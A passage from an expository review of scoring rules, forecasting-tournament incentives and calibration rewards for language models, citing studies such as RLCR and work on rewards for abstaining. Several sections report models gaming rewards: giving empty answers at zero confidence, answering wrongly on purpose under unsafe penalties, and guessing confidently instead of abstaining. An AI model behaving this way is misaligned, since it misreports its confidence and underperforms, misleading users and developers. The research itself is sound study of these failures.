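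They also consider an agent that can keep collecting evidence indefinitely. Eventually, each new observation moves the agent's belief only slightly, and raises its expected score by about half the curvature of $G$ at that belief times the variance of the movement. If the designer knows only a minimum size for the movements, and they could happen at any belief, the best smooth $G$ has the same curvature everywhere, which gives the Brier score. If the evidence consists of repeated yes/no observations, such as coin flips, beliefs move less when they are near 0 or 1, so $G$ needs more curvature there and the logarithmic score is best.

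#### Buying evidence one piece at a time

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, let the agent decide when to stop. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The agent can flip the coin as often as it likes, at a cost of $c$ per flip, before it reports the chance of heads on a later flip. If the true chance is $p$, the agent stops after roughly

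$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,G''(p)}{2c}}$$

flips, where $G''$ is the curvature. Neyman and colleagues first put all the rules on a common scale, on which an agent that never flips expects 0 and one that knows the coin's true chance expects 1 on average.

If each flip carries a penalty of 0.0001, the formula gives about 160 flips for any coin under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, it gives about 170 for a fair coin, about 100 for a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and about 35 for one that lands heads 1% of the time. The Brier score therefore gives an agent much less reason to study rare events.

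Neyman and colleagues combine these effects into an index of the agent's average error and derive the rule that minimises it. The logarithmic score leads to an error about 3% above the minimum, and the Brier score about 10% above. If the designer cares mostly about avoiding very large errors, the Brier score does better than the logarithmic score.

The choice among standard rules therefore matters fairly little in this setting, partly because each flip is so inexpensive. The proofs cover the limit in which the cost per flip approaches zero, though simulations with higher costs gave similar results. The error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per flip, so halving the error requires cutting that cost to one-sixteenth.

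#### Agents that dislike risk

All of these results assume that the agent cares only about its average payment. Liu and Saona show how an agent that also cares about risk can prefer to report dishonestly. Suppose an analyst believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75, and an investor pays 100 times the Brier score. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 earns 75 in either case, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

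Liu and Saona fix the rule for an agent whose utility from a payment $z$ is $-e^{-\theta z}$, where $\theta$ measures its dislike of risk. They replace each payment $s$ with $e^{-\theta s}$ and show that a rule is proper for this agent if the transformed payments come from a concave curve, just as ordinary proper rules come from a convex one. The best rule for encouraging a single check on a yes/no question comes from a curve shaped like an upside-down V, which peaks at the starting belief and whose exact form depends only on that belief and $\theta$.

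The designer has to know $\theta$, which is a demanding assumption. Liu and Saona also looked for rules that are proper for every value of $\theta$. Apart from special payments for claims of certainty, they found only two kinds, rules that pay a fixed amount regardless of the report and rules that pay more when the outcome the agent called more likely occurs, which is right-or-wrong scoring. A designer who knows nothing about the agent's attitude to risk therefore can't use this kind of payment to elicit exact probabilities. The problem is less pressing for language models, because reinforcement learning normally aims to maximise the average reward.

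### Training language models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied a proper scoring rule to language models that reason before they answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

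$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The first term rewards being right, and the second is the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly reports $q = p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

The average score rises with $p$, the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. With honest reporting, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

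Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA in which a third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer and another third lacked both. In a second experiment, they trained it on mathematics problems. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

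| Training subject | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
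| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the subject used for training, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and greatly improved calibration. On other subjects, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR improved it. But the stated confidence of even the better of the two RLCR models was still off by about 21 points on those subjects, which is too inaccurate for users to rely on.

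Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

A second model, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers are right, performed closer to RLCR. It matched RLCR on mathematics, and on other subjects the better of two such predictors came within 0.03 of RLCR's calibration error. RLCR's main advantage over this approach is that it needs only one model.

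The gains also varied between models. RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2, another 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

### When a model answers wrongly on purpose

The correctness term is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. These answers were always wrong, so the model was perfectly calibrated.

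Adding a correctness term doesn't make every proper rule safe. With the logarithmic score, the agent's best answer in the export example has a 60% chance of being right and earns 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average. If the agent writes nonsense and reports zero confidence, it earns 0, so it scores higher by being wrong on purpose. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed the reward for being right.

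Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in general. The reward must be proper, and it must give an honest model a higher expected score whenever its chance of being right is higher. They prove that every such reward is equivalent to an average over quizzes with different penalties for wrong answers, plus a possible bonus for being right. The Brier penalty meets these conditions if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. If it is weighted twice as heavily, the model gains by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score weighted equally with correctness, the threshold is about 65%.

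They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs:

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% |

The unsafe rewards did proportionally more damage on hard questions, as the thresholds predict. Both reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, but the double Brier penalty did hardly any harm on another. Damani and colleagues also had mixed results with the logarithmic score. Their model gave up entirely on a simple guessing game but still reached 59.5% on HotpotQA. An unsafe reward may therefore seem harmless if it is tested on only one task.

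A reward that passes the theoretical test can still train a model poorly, because the theory describes which behaviour earns the most reward, and training may not find that behaviour. One of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, cut accuracy on easy problems in the first mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) identifies one possible obstacle. If a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves calibration, because making right answers more likely also favours confident responses and so raises the model's average confidence. The paper therefore argues for separating the two goals during training. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps them together in the same reward as RLCR, but also uses the confidence the model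 expresses during its reasoning.

### Calibrated without looking

A forecaster in Neyman and colleagues' model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting a probability of one half for every coin, without flipping any of them. Similarly, the agent honestly reported 60% confidence without opening the logs.

In principle, RLCR's reward should encourage an agent to look for evidence. On the export bug, running the test raises the agent's expected reward from 0.36 to 0.811. Of that 0.451 gain, 0.3 comes from more right answers and 0.151 from better-informed confidence. The agent should therefore be willing to give up about 50% more reward to run the test than an agent that earns points only for being right. But Damani and colleagues' models couldn't search. When a relevant paragraph was missing, they could at best guess and lower their confidence, so the experiments don't show whether the reward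 would have led them to look for it.

A proper scoring rule can also preserve the reward for answering early. In the earlier two-turn case, where testing uses up a first answer of weight $w$, right-or-wrong scoring deterred the test once $w$ exceeded 0.5. Under RLCR's reward the threshold rises to about 1.25, but under the Brier score $1-(r-y)^2$ it falls to 0.2, because an honest forecast of 0.6 scores 0.76 on average without testing. Under the bare penalty $-(r-y)^2$, an early forecast loses 0.24 on average and silence loses nothing, so the agent runs the test whatever the weight. The two versions of the Brier score differ only by a constant and reward honesty equally, but they have opposite effects on an agent that can choose when to answer.

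## Forecasters who are scored again and again before the outcome

A forecasting tournament may keep a question open for months while participants revise their probabilities. Once the organisers know the outcome, they score the forecasts that stood on each date. Rewarding these interim forecasts doesn't have to discourage participants from gathering evidence, and under the right conditions it gives them a reason to gather it sooner.

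### Adding up proper scores

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent on Monday and again on Tuesday for the probability that the fault is in the date code, and will add the two Brier scores after finding the fault. Monday's report doesn't affect Tuesday's score, and the Brier score is strictly proper, so the agent does best by reporting its true belief on both days. The same argument works for any strictly proper rule, any number of reports and any weights the designer fixes beforehand.

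Early evidence improves every later score. An agent that runs its test before Monday's report expects to score about 0.911 each day, or 1.82 in total, compared with 1.52 if it never tests. The test therefore adds 0.302 points, twice what it adds when only one forecast is scored. If running the test deducts 0.2 points, the agent should skip it for a single forecast but run it for two. Waiting until Tuesday morning halves the gain, because the test then improves only Tuesday's score.

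Most tournaments average the daily scores instead of adding them. On a ten-day question, running the test before the first day raises the average by 0.151, while running it before the last day raises it by only 0.015. If only the last day were scored, the agent would gain the same amount from the test whenever it ran it. Averaging therefore favours early research but leaves little reward for evidence that becomes available only near the end.

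This argument assumes that forecasters can revise a forecast without effort or penalty and that forecasts don't affect the outcome. It also assumes that the outcome doesn't change how much each date counts toward the score, which was false in at least one large tournament.

### What tournaments reward and neglect

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, bases its scores on the logarithmic rule, rescaled so that a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns about 100. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a five-day question that ends in "yes". A forecaster enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third, which still stands on the fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

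A forecaster who makes no prediction scores 0 under this rule, and an honest forecaster never expects to score below 0, so entering early is safe on average, though it may earn few points. With a belief of 0.6, the export agent would expect about 3 points a day, compared with about 54 after running its test, so most of the reward comes from gathering evidence. Metaculus says it averages scores over time to encourage forecasters to keep updating.

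The platform also measures coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast. In older tournaments, Metaculus used coverage as a multiplier when dividing the prize money. In March 2024 it introduced a method based on the difference between each forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. The method adds these differences over all questions, counting a skipped question as 0, and pays prizes in proportion to the square of the total if it is positive. Squaring encourages people to enter many questions early. It also makes large totals disproportionately valuable, which could tempt someone to gamble in a short tournament. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only when there are enough independent questions.

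Forecasters are more tempted to misreport their probabilities when only the top few places win prizes. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament of five questions in which one forecaster knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 other players. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, and 17.3% of the time after distorting two forecasts in the most advantageous way.

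Scoring forecasters against each other also rewards copying. The crowd's median forecast is usually better than most of the individual forecasts in it, so a participant can score well by repeating it without looking at any evidence. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast at the beginning of many tournament questions. It can also use a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the platform reveals the crowd's forecast. This score rewards independent research before that moment but does not reward any work done afterwards.

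A tournament that averages penalties across questions discourages people from entering the hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone whose average Brier penalty is 0.16 should expect to worsen it by entering any question on which their honest probability is between 20% and 80%. At a belief of 0.6, the export agent expects a penalty of 0.24, so it should skip the question. After the test it expects a penalty of 0.089, so it should enter. Averaging rewards the agent for running the test before it forecasts, but the owner never receives its honest earlier estimate of about 60%.

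### Questions that end early

Good Judgment Open, another large forecasting site, scored each forecaster's last forecast of the day. According to Sempere and Lawsen's account of its rules in 2021, the site averaged these daily Brier penalties and multiplied the average by the share of the question's duration during which the forecaster had taken part. If a question planned for a year ended after two weeks, those two weeks counted as its full duration.

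Take a year-long question on which an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and otherwise won't happen at all. A forecast of $r$ during those two weeks counts fully if the event happens, but makes up only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

$$0.1(1-r)^2 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,r^2,$$

which is lowest when $r$ is about 0.74. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081, about three times the 0.026 for a forecast of 74%. Each day's score is proper taken alone, but the outcome decides how much the day counts.

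In general, a forecaster who believes $b$ does best to report $b/(b+(1-b)f)$, where $f$ is the early period's share of the question's planned duration. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and cannot happen later. The formula then gives 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1 instead of 0.01.

Metaculus avoids the problem by counting every day up to the scheduled end and scoring each day after the outcome as 0. The first two weeks then make up 2/52 of the score in both cases, so the honest forecast is best again. As a result, forecasters who are right early sometimes find their scores disappointingly small.

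This remedy works only if forecasters value late points as much as early ones. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading participant in another tournament about a question on a US antitrust lawsuit. The forecaster commented that a "yes" would soon bring a lot of points, while a "no" might take five years, and doubted that they would still care by then.

### Honest beliefs have no predictable drift

A forecaster who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise the probability should raise it today. An honest forecaster's belief $b_t$ on day $t$ therefore satisfies

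$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1}\mid \text{everything known at } t] = b_t,$$

and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The export agent's belief obeys this rule, since its possible values after the test average 0.6.

Under this property, a single forecast can still move steadily in one direction. Suppose an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days, if it hasn't happened already. The honest forecast starts at 68% and, as long as nothing happens, falls to 58%, 44%, 25% and then 0. On the first day, the 25% chance of a jump to 100% exactly balances the 75% chance of a fall to 58%. An observer therefore needs forecasts on many questions to detect a bias. If earlier forecasts predict the direction of later revisions across those questions, the forecaster is underreacting to evidence, overreacting to it or misreporting.

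### A charge for changing one's mind

A designer who wants steady forecasts might deduct points for revisions. In the export example, the agent has reported 0.6, and the test has returned "no", so its belief is now 0.143. The designer pays the Brier score minus 0.2 times the size of the change. For reports between the belief and the old forecast, the expected payment is

$$1-b(1-b)-(r-b)^2-0.2(0.6-r),$$

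with $b=0.143$. Its slope is zero when $r=b+0.1$, so the best report is 0.243. Moving the last tenth of the way to the truth would improve the Brier score by less than the extra deduction. With this charge, any belief within 0.1 of the old forecast leads to no revision at all, and the owner can't tell an agent that found nothing from one that found weak evidence.

The penalty for revising a forecast also makes the test less valuable. Even if the forecaster makes the best possible reports afterwards, the test adds about 0.085 to the expected score, compared with 0.151 without the penalty. A forecaster who can run the test before making a first forecast avoids the penalty, so it mainly discourages gathering evidence after that forecast.

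A deduction based on the square of the change makes forecasts drift predictably. If the deduction equals the squared change and the agent considers one date at a time, its forecast moves halfway to its belief each time, from 0.6 to 0.37, then to 0.26 and 0.20. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the later moves from the first, even though the agent learned nothing new in between.

### Reputation for consistency

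Human experts may resist revising their forecasts even when no points are deducted for it, because changing their minds affects how able they look. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes repeated investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager exaggerates new information at first, but later becomes unwilling to change the investments even when new information justifies it.

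Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, explains the reversal. Early on, a bold departure from the common view suggests good private information, but after several decisions a large change suggests that the earlier ones were wrong. Li builds a model to find when this pressure against changing one's mind disappears. In the model, a consultant reports twice on whether a project is good. The client later learns the truth and pays for the next job according to how able the consultant seems. Smart consultants have better information than mediocre ones, and every consultant's second piece of information is better than the first.

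If all consultants reported honestly, the client would think most highly of those who were right twice, then those who corrected a mistake, then those who abandoned a right answer, and last those who were wrong twice. Repeating the first report is therefore a gamble that leads to the best reputation if the first report was right and the worst if it was wrong.

In Li's most striking example, only one consultant in a thousand is smart. A smart consultant's first signal is right 95% of the time, and the second is always right. A mediocre consultant's first signal is no better than a coin flip, but the second is right 90% of the time. When the two signals conflict, the mediocre consultant still repeats the worthless first report about half the time, because admitting an early mistake would make the client less likely to believe the consultant is smart.

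Changing one's mind is sometimes a better sign of ability than consistency. Smart consultants whose information improves faster than other people's are confident enough to correct themselves. If the client pays a large enough premium for top ability, mediocre consultants gamble on repeating their first report so often that a change of mind indicates talent. If instead mediocre consultants' information improves faster and a correct first report is a strong sign of ability, everyone repeats the first report and the second is useless.

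The client could ask for just one report at the end. Consultants then report their latest signal honestly, but the client loses the information in their first signal, because Li's consultants can answer only "good" or "bad" and can't say how confident they are. Asking for both reports at the end doesn't recover that information, because consultants whose information improves give their final view twice. Li concludes that early reports are worth having when the client's decision requires very precise information, but that a single final report is better if the consultant is probably mediocre or if mediocre consultants improve faster than talented ones.

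### Payment for improving a forecast

The economist Robin Hanson proposed paying forecasters for the difference they make. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe the mechanism. A public forecast $r_{\text{old}}$ stands at any time, and anyone may replace it with $r_{\text{new}}$. When the outcome $y$ is known, that person receives

$$S(r_{\text{new}},y)-S(r_{\text{old}},y).$$

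If $S$ is proper, this payment is proper too, because the newcomer can't change the old forecast. Someone who makes the forecast worse has to pay. If the public forecast is 0.6 and $S$ is the Brier score, the agent expects to gain 0.151 by running its test and reporting the result, and nothing by leaving the forecast alone. When the payments are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the total improvement from the first forecast to the last and doesn't pay twice for the same information.

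When an agent supplies the starting forecast itself and the designer pays only for improvement, the agent benefits from making its first report bad, because that report's score is subtracted from the payment. At a belief of 0.6, an honest first report has an expected Brier score of 0.76, while a report of 0 has one of 0.40. An agent that first reports 0 and then corrects itself to 0.6 therefore expects to earn 0.36 without gathering any evidence. That is more than twice the 0.151 it could earn by reporting honestly and running the test.

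Testing would still add 0.151 to the agent's reward, so the agent might spoil its first report and gather evidence anyway, but the owner would have received a worthless forecast on Monday. If the designer also adds the first report's own score to the reward, that score cancels the deduction and the agent has no reason to prefer one first report over another. Honesty is strictly best only when the first report's score carries more weight than the deduction. Designers who train agents by rewarding progress face the same problem.

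Hanson's payment also fails if the forecasts decide what happens next. For example, an owner might install whichever of two patches has the higher public forecast, so that only the forecast for the installed patch can be scored. The public forecasts are a 50% chance that patch A works and a 70% chance that patch B does, but a forecaster knows that the true chances are 80% and 90%. If the forecaster corrects both, the owner installs B and the expected payment is 0.04. If the forecaster corrects only A's forecast, the owner installs A and the expected payment rises to 0.09, because the public forecast for A was further from the truth.

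Wang and Pfeiffer describe a remedy in which the decision-maker chooses at random, with some chance for every option, and divides each payment by the probability of the option chosen. A payment on an option with a 5% chance is multiplied by 20. On average, the payments then reward honesty again, but the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse.

### When one final report is enough

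A designer can encourage early research with or without repeated scoring. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, asked whether a designer who wants as much evidence gathering as possible needs interim reports. In their model, the agent reports only once. The designer can either ask for the report at the end and apply the same reward rule no matter when the agent found its evidence, or let the agent choose when to report and make the reward depend on the date.

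The model has a yes/no question and $T$ periods. In each period the agent can search at a cost $c$. A search produces an informative signal with probability $\lambda_1$ if the answer is yes and $\lambda_0$ if it is no. After one signal, there is nothing more to learn. The designer never sees whether the agent searched or what the agent found. Rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and may depend on the report, its date and the true answer.

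Finding nothing is also evidence. If $\mu_{t-1}$ is the agent's probability of "yes" after $t-1$ fruitless searches, another one changes it to

$$\mu_t=\frac{\mu_{t-1}(1-\lambda_1)}{\mu_{t-1}(1-\lambda_1)+(1-\mu_{t-1})(1-\lambda_0)}.$$

Signals are at least as likely when the answer is yes, so this probability falls or stays the same. In Li and Libgober's numerical example, $\lambda_1$ is 0.43 and $\lambda_0$ is 0.3. Ten searches without a signal lower the agent's belief from 67% to about 19%.

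#### Why rising rewards invite lies

A designer might try to keep the agent searching by offering larger rewards for later reports. This can work if everyone can see what the search finds. When only the agent can see it, the agent can "shirk and lie". Suppose a right answer earns 0.5 in the first period and 1 in the last. An agent that believes "yes" with probability 0.6 can do nothing until the last period, pretend that it searched, and expect to earn 0.6 instead of 0.3. An agent that finds decisive evidence in the first period also has a reason to hide it until the reward rises.

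Li and Libgober prove that a designer can always get an agent to search as much as possible with rewards that never rise while the agent has found nothing. As the search continues without a finding, the designer first lowers the reward the agent would get if the answer turned out to be yes. Once that reaches zero, the designer lowers the reward it would get if the answer turned out to be no.

#### The cases they solved

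The difficulty comes from the agent's changing belief. A V-shaped rule gives the strongest incentive when its point is at the agent's current belief, but fruitless searches keep moving that belief. Whether the designer must adjust the reward depends on what a search can find:

| What a search can find | What gets the most searching |
|---|---|
| Signals equally likely under both answers, so finding nothing changes no beliefs | One final report, with a V-shaped rule at the starting belief |
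| Only conclusive proof, of "yes" or of "no" | One final report, with a V-shaped rule whose point may be away from the starting belief |
| Only one kind of signal, which raises the probability of "yes" | One final report, sometimes with a reward even for a wrong answer |
| Inconclusive signals in both directions, with slow drift and enough time | Reports at any time, with offers that expire |

When a search can find only conclusive proof, lowering the reward for a correct "no" over time is counterproductive. An agent that searches to the end answers "no" whenever that is the correct answer, because it has found either proof or nothing. Keeping the reward for a correct "no" at its maximum therefore helps this agent at least as much as one that stops early.

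If the only kind of signal available is inconclusive, the agent may end up moderately confident. The designer can add an option that gives some reward whichever answer is right. This makes moderate confidence more rewarding, so the agent has a better reason to start gathering evidence.

When signals in both directions are inconclusive, rewarding a single report can't always keep the agent searching. At first "yes" is more likely, so a large reward for a correct "no" encourages the agent to look for evidence of "no" without tempting it to answer immediately. After many fruitless searches, "no" has become the likely answer, and the same reward would tempt the agent to stop searching and answer "no". The designer therefore wants to withdraw the large reward after a while, but if the agent reports only once, at the end, it could still claim that reward after a long search.

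In the numerical example, if the answer is yes, each search produces evidence for "yes" with probability 1/3 and evidence for "no" with probability 1/10. If the answer is no, those probabilities are 1/10 and 1/5. When each search costs between 0.041 and 0.049, expiring offers can keep the agent searching for all ten periods, but no scoring rule with one final report can.

For starting beliefs below one half, Li and Libgober describe a simple contract of this kind. A right "yes" always pays 1, and a right "no" pays $\mu_{t-1}/(1-\mu_{t-1})$, which is 0.67 when the belief $\mu_{t-1}$ is 0.4 and 0.43 when it has fallen to 0.3. The point of the V moves down as the agent's belief falls. The agent has no reason to delay, because waiting never improves the offer.

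Expiring offers have an advantage only when there is enough time, and Li and Libgober found no difference between the two methods with only two periods. The extra searching may also change beliefs only slightly, which matters a great deal if it changes a decision and very little otherwise. In their model, a designer can therefore often do without interim reports. When early reports do help, it is because an offer can expire before the agent is tempted to collect it without searching.

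### Predictable updates in language models

The martingale property gives researchers a way to check reasoning on questions that nobody can answer yet. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied it to six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models worked on forecasting questions, opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. He and colleagues then fitted the line

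$$\Delta b=\beta_1 b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0+\epsilon,$$

where $\Delta b$ is the change in belief. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero for an ideal reasoner, and it is positive if beliefs that start higher tend to move further up.

When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on opinions. An average of 0.037 means that a starting probability 50 points higher went with an update almost two points higher at each step. Instructions to think critically lowered the overall average from 0.075 to 0.072, a change well within the margin of error. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

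He and colleagues interpret a positive score as entrenchment, meaning a bias towards the model's existing estimate. The slope alone can't establish this, because a model that starts too close to 50% and becomes suitably confident as it reasons would also have a positive score. The forecasting results support entrenchment more directly, because the combinations with larger scores also had worse Brier scores. At a score of 0.04, forecasts were on average worse than always answering 50%. He and colleagues found no such relationship for the conference papers and attribute its absence to inconsistent decisions by the reviewers.

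The study has little to do with rewards for early answers. The models received no score for their interim beliefs, and He and colleagues examined how they reasoned from the information they already had, without letting them search for new evidence. The results show that opinions can become predictable even without a penalty for changing them.

He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective. Using it alone would be dangerous, because a model that never changed its forecast would have only zero updates and so get a perfect score. Training would also need a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues' reward includes one, but it scores only a single confidence, given with the answer. Scoring the model's forecast on several dates would penalize it for failing to update on evidence. In the export example, a model that ran the test but didn't update its forecast on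 the result would lose 0.151 on every later date.

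## Right-or-wrong grading and rewards for saying "I don't know"

Most tests of language models mark answers right or wrong without requiring a probability, and they count "I don't know" as wrong. Even an agent that is only 1% sure of its answer therefore does better on average by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. A blank scores zero and a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher, so a developer who chooses by score will choose it. Giving both models a search engine doesn't change this, because some searches fail and guessing after a failed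 search still scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty.

Many facts are rare in a model's training text, which leaves the model with many things to guess. Correct grammar appears millions of times, but a particular person's birthday may appear only once. Kalai and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model trained only to imitate the text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In a summary for OpenAI, they add that such errors aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

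They also examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which accepts a software patch if it passes the project's tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

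$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and a target of 0.9 gives 9.

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Unlike most earlier work on language models, the proposal states the penalty in the question and changes the benchmarks that developers already compete on, instead of adding specialist tests that they can ignore. If the penalty is secret, no single model is best in general, because higher penalties favor more cautious models. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers.

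*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model.

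*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* then tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from 2025. Each model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
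| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Adding the safeguard lowers accuracy under ordinary grading, but it helps every model when the scoring is stated. The middle column is a slightly generous comparison because the model there picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

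This remedy faces several objections, some of which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves. Users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may still misjudge how much a mistake matters to a particular user. Grading each response as right, wrong or abstain also gives no credit for a hedged answer or a clarifying question. If a user asks about "phones" and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may count as right. The shop's owner would have the same problem with an agent that repaired the wrong export.

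Some newer evaluations penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge, deducts a point for each wrong answer and gives no points for abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models tested scored below zero. But Kalai and colleagues (2026) still describe the vast majority of popular evaluations as graded right-or-wrong.

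### Training on problems with no answer

Developers also use right-or-wrong grading as a reward in training, where it changes the model directly. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect with mathematics problems that have no answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems in one of five ways:

- deleting a necessary fact
- making a necessary fact vague
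- adding an impossible condition
- asking about something the problem never mentions
- deleting the question itself

In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Song and colleagues removed the detail that the numbers start from 1. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Song and colleagues reviewed 300 altered problems by hand and judged 87% of the alterations successful, so some of the "unanswerable" training problems probably had answers.

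They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and included an instruction in every question to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But ordinary training still reduced refusals of unanswerable questions in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. On UMWP, a set of altered word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards, a fall of about 73%.

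Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for refusing to answer them. The table compares training with and without this mixture.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on their own altered problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
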